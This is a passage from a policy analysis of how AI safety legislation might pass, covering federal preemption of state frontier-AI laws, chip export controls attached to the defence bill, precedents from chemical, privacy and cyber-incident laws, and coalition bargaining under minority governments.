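The June draft had the broadest preemption clause. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would preempt any state law that specifically targets the development of AI models. The draft spared general laws, common-law lawsuits, and rules on how people use AI. Trahan's office named a California law on training-data summaries as one that would be preempted, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the clause could also preempt the three frontier laws.

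Under Section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the audit duty would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the preemption clause would also have lasted three years. But developers would have had up to a year to hire their first auditor, so they could have received three years of preemption in exchange for about two years of audits.

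Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own AI purchases.

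Within its three areas, though, the ban is wider than the federal duties that would replace the state laws. It protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, whereas the duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations. A state therefore couldn't require incident reports from a smaller developer, even if no federal rule required them. The ban would also stop states from requiring reports on any "material failure of a safety mitigation", which is not on the bill's list of reportable incidents. The Under Secretary can raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so more companies could end up with no state or federal duties in these areas.

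The word "new" is also ambiguous, and a court will have to interpret it if Congress doesn't clarify it. It could cover only duties that states add after the bill passes, which would spare California's SB 53. But in the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, and all three have already been enacted.

The fear of going first also applies within the bill, because the ban on state duties takes effect immediately and the federal duties start later. The Under Secretary gets 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers get at least a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The largest developers also need a licensed verifier, but their one-year deadline starts only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for new clients. If the bill became law in March 2027, states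 could lose their framework rules at once and wait until March 2028 for the federal version. Because of this gap, AVERI asked in its statement in Capitol Releases that state laws stay in force "until their federal replacements are ready".

States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue developers under the federal law, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's on hold. The bill would also protect developers by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

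Trahan's November outline would displace only weaker state laws, an approach called floor preemption. This gives developers very little, because a company that obeys the federal rule will usually satisfy a weaker state rule too. For example, the federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline, and a developer might have one less form to file.

It can also be hard to tell which law is stricter. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours, but only when an incident had killed someone. The state's deadline would be shorter than the FRONTIER Act's, but its law would cover far fewer incidents. Unless the final bill text specifies how to compare the laws, a court may have to decide whether to compare them clause by clause or as a whole.

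Anthropic's draft is closer to the July bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private text that would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. The framework behind the draft covers developers that build very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

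The main difference is in the power to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can issue a stop order first, and the developer can contest it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

The draft is good evidence that Anthropic would accept testing, outside evaluation and incident reporting in exchange for preemption. It is weaker evidence about other frontier developers, because Anthropic had already endorsed SB 53 and so was among the most likely to agree.

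### What happens when both halves expire together

An expiry date matters because it decides who will need the next deal.

| What ends after three years | What remains if Congress does nothing | Who needs a new law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption and duties, as in the June draft | state laws only | both sides |
| Preemption only | state laws and federal duties | developers |
| Duties only | no duties at either level | safety advocates |
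| Nothing, as in the FRONTIER Act | preemption and federal duties | whichever side is unhappy |

If both halves of the deal expire on the same date, neither side can keep its half and refuse to talk. In the earlier example, each side loses its gain of 1 if the deal isn't renewed, so both have a reason to negotiate again.

Three years could change those values, however. Developers would already have audit routines by then, so the duties would be cheaper to continue, and auditors, with a business to protect, would lobby to keep them. States can generally enforce a preempted law again once the federal ban ends, so the advocates could fall back on the states' 2026 laws, though these might be badly out of date. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told a panel on 1 December, arguing against a freeze of that length. But legislatures that had waited three years might pass many laws at once,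 which would give developers a strong reason to renew the deal.

A deadline also helps members who want neither half of the deal, since they only have to block renewal until the law expires. Renewal can stall even for laws that are much less disputed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability, and Roll Call reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay its long-term renewal. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft's transparency rules would have expired along with the audits, so a stalemate over renewal would have ended most of the federal safety duties.

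### How two earlier trades ended

Congress has combined federal duties with limits on state law before, in chemical regulation. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was so weak that the Environmental Protection Agency restricted only a handful of existing chemicals in forty years. A court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban in 1991. Meanwhile, states wrote their own restrictions, and manufacturers came to want a federal regulator that the public would trust.

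The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency stronger powers to order tests and a duty to review chemicals already in use. In exchange, it limited how states could regulate chemicals. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. The House passed the bill 403–12 on 24 May 2016, the Senate passed it by voice vote on 7 June, and President Obama, a Democrat, signed it that month.

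That law overrides state restrictions one chemical at a time, mostly after the agency has either restricted the chemical or found that it poses no unreasonable risk. States also can't add restrictions while the agency reviews a high-priority chemical. They kept the restrictions they had imposed before 22 April 2016, along with older laws such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals. They can also still require reporting and disclosure.

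The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 offered a similar trade. Companies would have gotten a single national privacy law in most areas, and consumers would have gotten new rights, including a limited right to sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 on 20 July 2022. California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán cast the two votes against it.

Californians had strengthened their own privacy law by ballot in 2020, and the bill would have displaced much of it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, objected that the bill did not guarantee the same protections, and the House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the responsible Senate committee, also thought the bill's enforcement was too weak. The bill failed even though, as Butler (2025) points out in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*,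 the talks were bipartisan and the bill would have left states free to act outside its scope.

Several differences help explain the two outcomes. The chemical law let states keep most of the rules they already had, and its main limits on states took effect when the federal government acted. Almost everyone, including the industry, thought the existing federal chemical law was broken. The privacy bill would have overridden a California law that many Californians preferred, and the Speaker who controlled the House floor was from California. We can't tell from two cases which difference mattered most.

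Section 9(b) looks more like the privacy bill. It has no clear exemption for existing laws and would take effect before most of the federal duties. It would also forbid the kind of reporting and disclosure rules that the chemical law left to the states. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, is from New York, whose RAISE Act is one of the clause's targets. He may not share Pelosi's view, but he will probably hear the same complaint from his state.

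A bill closer to the chemical law would lift each state duty only when the matching federal duty came into force. States could enforce their incident-reporting rules until the federal reporting channel opened, and Illinois could enforce its audit requirement until federal audits began. This would address AVERI's objection, and the only added burden on developers would be a period of overlap.

### Is one national rule worth the price?

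The industry's best-known estimate is from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), who estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reports, so the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are right, the bill would deliver only part of the saving, because the estimate covers state AI laws in general but Section 9(b) would displace only rules on catastrophic risk.

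CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. As an example of the trouble this can cause, its president, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses.

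Both points are reasonable, but neither has much to do with the trade on offer. The FRONTIER Act would leave state laws on protecting minors in place, and the three states' frontier laws apply only to developers of the largest models. For those developers, the better argument is that although the three laws are similar now, a fourth state could define an incident or an audit differently. That has become more likely since November, when Democrats took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues.

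Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, told the panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. States would then have less reason to go further, and courts could resolve direct conflicts between federal and state rules. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonised national approach. Butler's proposal could come close to providing that, because a demanding federal floor could make the rules nearly uniform in practice. But developers would have no guarantee of uniformity, because any of the fifty state legislatures could still go further.

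State legislators from both parties make a different case. On 16 June, 203 of them asked Congress to remove preemption from the June draft, warning that the industry would use the clause in court against other state laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The sponsors partly addressed this concern in July by narrowing the clause to three areas.

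The legislators also argue that states can act while Congress is stuck and try different approaches. The usual reply is that a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. Fiefia, who signed the letter, partly agrees. He told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Yet he plans to bring back his Utah bill, which would require the safety plans and incident reports that Section 9(b) would bar. He might drop it if a good federal law existed, but neither he nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive one within a year.

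State laws have probably made companies more willing to accept federal safety rules in exchange for preemption, and safety advocates less willing to make that trade. Large frontier developers already publish safety frameworks under California's law, and Illinois will require the biggest to have auditors from 2028, so federal versions of these duties would add little to their costs. Each new state law also makes protection from further ones more valuable to them. Advocates, however, would be giving up laws they already have to get similar duties from Congress.

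A federal bill can still offer the advocates two things that none of the three states has passed: licensed verifiers who judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and government authority to shut down a dangerous model. Developers are more reluctant to accept these. NetChoice objected to the licensed audits in the June draft, and Anthropic would let the government stop a model only with a judge's approval.

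## Can a single measure pass inside a must-pass bill?

Trading safety duties for preemption requires a deal between two wary sides. A sponsor with one fairly narrow measure can sometimes avoid that negotiation by adding the measure to a must-pass bill, which legislators feel bound to enact. In Congress, these are mainly spending bills and the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Maggie Eastland notes in a December 2026 report carried by Business Standard that the defence bill has passed every year for half a century.

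Suppose every senator values the defence bill at +10, and most of them value a rule on tracking AI chips at −2. The rule would fail by itself. Inside the defence bill it passes, because its opponents still gain 8 by voting yes, and the rule's sponsor doesn't have to offer them anything. But she has to get the rule into the bill first, and even majority support for the rule wouldn't guarantee that.

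### Who has to agree before the vote

A measure usually gets into the defence bill in four steps:

1. The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes its own version. A member can add a measure there or propose it later as a floor amendment. In the House, the Rules Committee chooses which amendments get a vote. The Senate mostly adds amendments in large groups by unanimous consent, so one senator can keep a measure out.
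2. Senior members of the two Armed Services committees negotiate a single text. If a measure falls under another committee's subject, they normally ask that committee's leaders in both chambers to approve it. The party leaders have to accept it too.
3. The White House and the companies affected lobby for final changes.
4. Each chamber votes once on the finished text, usually with no chance to amend it, and the president signs or vetoes the whole bill.

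The negotiators can drop a measure at any point before they finish the text, even if a chamber has already voted for it. They can also add one that neither chamber has passed.

A measure attached to a must-pass bill therefore needs the consent of a small group, most of whom can block it, instead of its own majority. If six people must agree, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, all six will agree only about 26% of the time. In practice they influence each other, and a Speaker who wants a measure can pressure a reluctant chair.

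The final vote on a must-pass bill is very weak evidence of support for a measure attached to it. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77–20 for its version of the defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, a measure on chip exports. In December it passed the final version, without that Act, by the same vote.

A vote against the bill is also weak evidence of a senator's view on any single measure in it. On 14 July 2026 a Senate vote to open debate on the next defence bill failed 50–46, with 60 votes needed. *US Senate blocks $1.15 trillion defense authorization bill* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines, except that John Thune, the Republican leader, switched his vote for procedural reasons. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to spending levels. Elizabeth Warren must have voted no, although she supports all three of the chip bills proposed for that year's defence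 bill.

The president is in much the same position as the senators. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump wants the defence money badly enough to sign the bill with almost anything in it. That is probably true of most attachments. However, Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because Congress had refused to add a repeal of internet companies' liability protection, and Congress overrode the veto.

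### Why chip controls failed in 2025 and advanced in 2026

The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, led a lobbying campaign against it with the White House's support, and the negotiators removed it in December 2025. (They also left out preemption of state AI laws.)

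Members tried again in 2026 with three bills, which Eastland describes as follows:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, also from Banks, would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in overseas data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a tracking or inventory system that can prevent their diversion to countries like China.
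- The MATCH Act would restrict the equipment used to make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then impose controls on foreign companies.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. His committee handles export controls in the Senate, and Eastland's sources said he was the last lawmaker who had to approve. House and Senate leaders had already approved. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that he had never signalled support before. One chair could apparently have held up all three bills by waiting.

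The most visible change since 2025 was in Nvidia's standing. In November a scandal broke involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a customer suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and Thune called new limits highly probable. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, also supported adding them.

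But the scandal can't explain how the bills became candidates. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in mid-July that all three would go into the Senate's defence bill. In WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks announced that his was already in. The GAIN AI Act had got at least that far a year earlier, then failed in the final negotiations. Nvidia's troubles better explain why the new bills survived those negotiations.

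Banks had also made his proposal easier for the White House to accept by presenting the AI OVERWATCH Act as writing Trump's own policy into law. Trump has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips. But the Act would also require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress, before approving exports of less advanced chips, that the sales meet certain conditions, including that they would not reduce American supply.

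The MATCH Act's sponsors also made a concession. An earlier version banned equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the revised version would let them do so with American permission. The election may also have helped, because Republican leaders could write the controls on their own terms before Democrats took over in January.

Nobody can cleanly separate these causes, and the bills could still fail. As of 3 December, the final text was unpublished and neither chamber had voted on it. Without that text, it is hard even to describe the bills accurately. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act that permanently bans sales of the most advanced chips, but Eastland's later report describes a ban of at least 18 months. Around the time of Scott's approval, which should have raised the odds, Brendan Steinhauser of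 the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace that there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, published by Mangalorean.com, reports that the Senate passed another chip bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, by itself. The bill would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines collected from companies that break the export rules. It then needed its own vote in the House, whereas both chambers vote on a measure in the defence bill when they vote on the whole bill.

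### Is chip tracking a form of compute disclosure?

The Chip Security Act comes closest to compute disclosure that covers computing clusters rather than training runs. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points to a clause that would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. An official with that record could add up the chips at each foreign site. Rehman says she has no legal expertise, but she quotes the bill at length.

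The official could then estimate how much computation a site can do. Suppose the record lists 50,000 chips in one place, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so they could reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The official still wouldn't know whether the owner had used those 58 days to train one large model or to run an existing model for customers.

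The bill differs from compute disclosure in other ways too:

| | Chip Security Act | Compute disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | exporters and others responsible for the chips | AI developers or cluster operators |
| Which chips | advanced chips sent abroad | could include those in the United States |
| What triggers a report | a failed check or signs of tampering | a large training run or a large cluster |
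| Purpose | to stop smuggling | to show who can train powerful models |

The Act also doesn't require the department to keep the record of locations, so it could pass and leave the government with no list of large clusters. Even a complete list would omit every cluster in the United States.

The tracking requirement has become less strict. According to the U.S. Congress text, the Senate version as introduced would have required location verification within 180 days. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 allows a year and accepts alternatives to location signals, such as periodic site inspections. Rehman objects that a company expecting an inspection could move smuggled chips elsewhere beforehand.

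A draft filed with the House Rules Committee would also allow an American company to certify periodically that it still controls its chips. That option is closer to a disclosure rule than to tracking, since officials would know what the company had certified.

Companies could also object to measuring training runs for compute disclosure, much as the chip industry has objected to tracking rules. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That is only his account, and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November the company announced it would require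 some overseas cloud providers to use software that can locate its processors, so the basic idea seems workable.

### How cyber incident reporting became law

The closest precedent for AI incident reporting is the duty to report cyberattacks. A comprehensive cybersecurity bill failed in the Senate in 2012, and Congress tried almost every route before creating that duty in 2022.

| Year | Measure | Route | Result |
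| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Cybersecurity Act | one comprehensive bill | blocked in the Senate, 52–46 and then 51–47, with 60 needed |
| 2014 | security of federal networks, voluntary standards, workforce | several narrow bills | enacted with little opposition |
| 2015 | sharing information about cyber threats | passed the Senate 74–21, then attached to a spending law | enacted; spending law passed 316–113 and 65–33 |
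| 2021 | incident reporting | attached to the House's defence bill | dropped from the final version |
| 2022 | incident reporting | attached to a spending law | enacted; House voted in two parts, 361–69 and 260–171, and the Senate 68–31 |

The 2012 bill, from the independent Joe Lieberman and the Republican Susan Collins, combined information sharing with security standards for critical infrastructure such as power grids. Business groups, led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, feared the standards would become regulation. The sponsors made the standards voluntary, but the bill still fell eight votes short in August and nine short in November.

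Setting that dispute aside and splitting the comprehensive bill let Congress pass the easier parts as separate laws in 2014. These laws updated the security rules for federal agencies, gave the government's cyber centre a legal basis, and supported voluntary standards and training. Like the House Science Committee's eleven AI bills, they imposed no significant new duties on private companies.

Information sharing was harder because companies wanted protection from lawsuits and privacy groups feared surveillance. Republican leaders tried to add an information-sharing bill to the defence bill in June 2015, but they got only 56 of the 60 votes they needed, partly because Democrats wanted a proper debate. The Senate then passed it as a separate bill, 74–21. The House had already passed two versions, so negotiators merged the texts and put the result in the December spending law.

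The information-sharing measure had won more Senate votes than the spending law later did, so its supporters weren't trying to get around the lack of a majority. Attaching it to the spending law let them avoid another round of floor votes on the merged text, which privacy advocates thought had weaker protections than the earlier versions.

Congress took up mandatory reporting next, after a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel pipeline, in May 2021. The House put a reporting requirement in its defence bill that year, and a bipartisan group of senators negotiated their own version. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, objected to how many businesses it would cover. The senators ran out of time to settle his objection, and the final defence bill left out the requirement.

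On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Senate unanimously passed the requirement as part of a larger cyber bill. The House didn't take up that bill. Instead, negotiators put the reporting part into a spending bill, which President Biden signed on 15 March. The reporting part is called the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA.

CIRCIA requires companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour deadline. Much like Nathaniel Moran's AI incident bill, CIRCIA also limits how regulators can use the reports against the companies that file them.

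In both the cyber and the chip cases, a measure was left out of one must-pass bill, a security scare followed, and the measure then did better in the next. This is encouraging for sponsors of AI incident reporting after the Hugging Face breach, but both examples come from subjects on which the parties already agreed fairly widely. Many measures that are left out of one must-pass bill are also left out of the next.

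Passing CIRCIA also didn't settle Rick Scott's question about who should report. Congress left much of that to the agency, which proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations. Many businesses objected that this was too broad. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. At the start of 2026, almost four years after the law passed, no company had to file a report under it.

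An AI law could have the same problem. Moran's bill, for example, lets the Secretary of Commerce decide which models to cover. The FRONTIER Act instead sets compute and revenue thresholds in the bill itself, which should leave fewer companies arguing about whether they are covered.

### How often bills become law inside other bills

Attaching a measure to another bill is a normal way to pass it in Congress. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) looked for "hitchhikers", which are bills whose contents became law as part of another bill, among those introduced between 1993 and 2014. They found that more Senate bills became law as hitchhikers on House bills than on their own.

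Counting bills that pass inside other bills also makes Congress look less partisan. Members of the minority party rarely get their own bills enacted, but they have more success getting their proposals into other members' bills. A count of enacted bills would therefore understate the chances of a sponsor of AI rules who doesn't control the floor.

The study counts bills that passed inside larger ones, but it doesn't show that they would have failed alone. The 2015 information-sharing bill, for example, might well have passed by itself with more time. A sponsor also can't use the count to estimate her odds, because nobody records every request that a chair quietly turns down.

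Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001) studies omnibus laws, which he defines as unusually long laws that cover at least three major policy areas or ten narrower topics. Congress used them increasingly from the late 1940s to the mid-1990s, and he concluded that they helped it get around gridlock. By his definition, a defence bill with chip controls and AI rules added would probably qualify, but a short bill with the three AI safety measures wouldn't.

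A measure attached to a larger bill can also be dropped because of objections to the rest of the bill, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act was. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2024, and congressional leaders then put it in a year-end spending bill. Trump and Elon Musk attacked that bill for other reasons, and the shorter bill that replaced it left the Act out.

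The Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the Take It Down Act as a standalone bill. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May. So Congress can impose a duty on technology companies through a standalone bill. The Act had unusual advantages, including sympathetic victims and a campaign by the first lady, Melania Trump. Digital rights groups warned that platforms would take down lawful material to be safe, but few members were willing to vote against the bill.

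The 409–2 vote also means that a House member who later wants to weaken the TAKE IT DOWN Act has probably voted for it by name. CIRCIA lacks this advantage because members who voted for the 2022 spending law that included it can say they were voting to fund the government.

### Does attachment avoid scrutiny?

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in Townhall that Congress should keep the chip controls out of the defence bill. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. He thinks the chip bills could likewise push customers towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

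His example shows that a bad export rule can be hard to undo once it is in a statute, which would be just as true of a standalone law. The objection specific to attachment is that members cannot vote on the chip rules separately or amend them in the final text, and may have only days to read a very long bill. House rules call for 72 hours between publication and a vote, but a majority can waive that requirement.

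Supporters can reply that most of the work on a measure happens before it joins a must-pass bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the vote as 42–0. By then the bill had been public for ten months, long enough for the industry to oppose it in writing. A member had also filed a version with the House Rules Committee in August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025), and another version circulated as a filing with that committee in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026). CIRCIA had gone through a Senate committee and passed the Senate unanimously before Congress added it to the spending law.

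This reply is good when the negotiators attach the text that the committee approved. It is weaker for the parts they rewrite afterwards, such as the MATCH Act's rules on servicing machines or the length of the ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act. The committee supported the general idea of those parts, but only the negotiators have examined the version that would become law. Publishing each attachment beside its committee text, with the changes marked, would answer much of the objection while letting the sponsor keep her measure in the bill.

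### Could an AI safety duty go the same way?

The defence bill already carries AI testing and reporting rules, but they apply to the government's own systems. Lau and colleagues report that the bill enacted in December 2025 requires intelligence agencies to track how safe, effective and fair their AI models are. It also sets similar testing standards for publicly available models that the agencies use. The House's 2026 version would create a programme to report and fix AI incidents across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

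These provisions fit easily into a defence bill because the Armed Services committees already oversee the departments involved. A reporting duty for every frontier developer would also need the approval of the committees on commerce and science. In the House, Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren will probably chair those committees from January 2027. A sponsor might get further by starting with developers that sell models to the military and requiring them to report incidents as a condition of the contract. That requirement wouldn't cover developers that choose not to sell to the military.

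Other people also want to attach measures to the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes one such measure, which would presumably interest the AI companies more than their critics. Each new request gives the negotiators another dispute to settle, and they can avoid all these disputes by rejecting every request.

A sponsor who wants incident reporting in the next defence bill would benefit from getting a committee vote on it first. The FRONTIER Act hasn't had a committee vote. The House Science Committee has voted on a bill on reporting AI flaws, but reporting under it would be voluntary.

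## How do minority governments pass laws with changing partners?

A member of Congress can attach a measure to a bill that already has a majority, but a minority government needs votes from outside the cabinet even to pass its budget. *Flexibel, stabil und effektiv?*, a review of the research (Thürk and Stecker 2023), reports that minority governments made up about a quarter of governments in parliamentary democracies in the 1980s and more than a third in the 2010s.

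Opposition parties can have good reasons to keep a minority government in office without joining it. Thürk and Stecker cite an analysis of 971 elections in 74 countries, in which governing parties lost an average of 4% of the vote at the next election. A party that can get the laws it wants while in opposition may prefer to avoid that loss. Kaare Strøm made this argument in his 1990 book *Minority Government and Majority Rule*, against the usual view that minority governments were weak and unstable.

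### A standing partner or a new one each time

Strøm placed the working methods of minority governments on a scale. At one end, a party outside the cabinet promises lasting support in exchange for policy concessions. The Dutch cabinet of 2010–2012 relied on Geert Wilders's party in this way, and its voting record looked much like that of a majority coalition. At the other end, the government looks for a new majority for each bill, as Danish governments are known for doing.

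Many minority governments rely on guaranteed support for some votes and changing partners for others. In New Zealand, support parties guarantee their votes on the budget and confidence motions, and the government passes other laws with varying combinations of them.

Standing agreements have become much more common. Thürk and Stecker report that the share of minority cabinets with formal support partners rose from 6% in the 1970s to 65% in the 2010s. These agreements also seem to help governments survive. *It's time we rescued minority governments from their reputation for instability*, by Krauss and Thürk, compares 471 governments in 30 countries since 1977. Minority cabinets with a public, written agreement lasted as long as majority cabinets, while those without one fell sooner. Part of the difference may exist because parties that already get on well are more likely to sign.

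A standing agreement often doesn't cover AI, so a minister who wants an evaluation requirement may still have to negotiate for it separately. The agreement helps indirectly by keeping the government in office long enough to pass a slow-moving bill.

### Why a party in the middle can choose its partner

Suppose the parties disagree about how strict AI safety rules should be, on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 10 (the strictest duties anyone proposes). The government holds 35 of 100 seats and wants a 5. A strict party with 33 seats wants a 9, and a lenient party with 32 seats wants a 2. Each party votes for whichever option is closer to what it wants.

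If there is no law yet, the government can propose one at 5. The strict party would be 4 points from its ideal instead of 9, so it votes yes and the bill passes with 68 votes. If an earlier parliament had left a law at 10, the government could propose the same 5 and pass it with the lenient party, which would be 3 points from its ideal instead of 8. Both times, the government gets exactly what it wants without making concessions.

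A government at one end of the scale has a harder time. If the lenient party governs and the existing law is a 7, the middle party, at 5, will reject anything below 3 because it would be further from its position than the existing law. The government therefore can't get the 2 it wants. If the existing law is a 4, the government can't relax it at all, because both other parties prefer a 4 to anything lower.

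Control over the text matters too. If the other parties can amend the lenient government's bill, they will move it from 3 back up to at least 5, which both prefer. George Tsebelis, known for his theory of veto players (the actors who must agree before a policy can change), stressed the advantages of holding a middle position and controlling the agenda. Thürk likewise argues in *Prelegislative bargaining under minority governments* that a cabinet with both has to concede less to its partners.

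The example leaves out two difficulties. The strict party may vote against a 5, even though it prefers that to no law, because it expects to win the next election and pass a 9. And a party in the middle on taxes isn't necessarily in the middle on AI. In Congress, for instance, the Republican Josh Hawley wants stricter testing than many Democrats do. So a government's usual partners may be the wrong ones for an AI bill.

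### How often the partners really change

Canada had a Liberal minority government in 2004–2005 and a Conservative one in 2006–2008, neither with a formal partner. For the conference paper *Legislative Coalitions and Minority Governments in Canada*, Godbout and Høyland (2009) collected every recorded vote from both parliaments. The table shows how often most members of each opposition party voted with the government on government motions.

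| Party | With the Liberal government | With the Conservative government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Democratic Party (left) | 79% | 24% |
| Bloc Québécois (Quebec nationalist) | 45% | 59% |
| Largest opposition party | about a third (Conservatives) | 59% (Liberals) |

Both governments changed partners, but not at random. The Liberals mostly worked with the New Democrats, the party closest to them in views. The two parties together were one seat short of a majority, so the Liberals often needed the Bloc as well. Support could require large concessions. In May 2005 the New Democrats got $4.6 billion of extra spending added to the budget. The spending passed by 153 votes to 152, after a Conservative changed parties and the Speaker broke a tie.

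The Conservatives had more choice, since either the Liberals or the Bloc could give them a majority. Yet both parties voted with them on 31% of government motions, while the Liberals alone did so on 18% and the Bloc alone on 17%. This counts against William Riker's theory that politicians build coalitions only as large as they need to win. An opposition party can support a bill because it agrees with it, even when the government doesn't need its votes.

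Some of the voting had little to do with left and right. *Legislative Voting in the Canadian Parliament* (Godbout and Høyland, 2011), a later article covering three parliaments, found a second line of conflict that divided the Bloc from everyone else. A party with such a special concern can be an easy partner. Thürk and Stecker summarise Bonnie Field's work on Spain, where regional parties often have modest ambitions for national policy. They support minority governments in return for more autonomy and money for their regions. A government could presumably pass an AI law in the same way, by giving a party with no strong view on AI something it wants on another issue.

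A minority government that could reach a majority with any of several parties won't necessarily work with all of them. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had a minority cabinet of Social Democrats and Greens from 2010 to 2012. Ganghof and his co-authors compared 1,028 laws that the state passed between 1985 and 2017, and found that the minority cabinet did not include more parties in its majorities than majority cabinets had. It changed partners only to a limited extent.

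Opposition parties can also form a majority without the government. In Canada, they passed a motion requiring the Conservative government to meet its climate commitments under the Kyoto Protocol. Thürk and Stecker cite 2022 research by Thürk showing that governments without a fixed partner are especially prone to this. A Danish government lost more than 100 parliamentary votes between 1982 and 1988, mainly on foreign policy, and stayed in office because it had decided that foreign policy was secondary. So an AI safety bill may not need a minority government's support if the government cares more about other things.

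### The bills that governments never introduce

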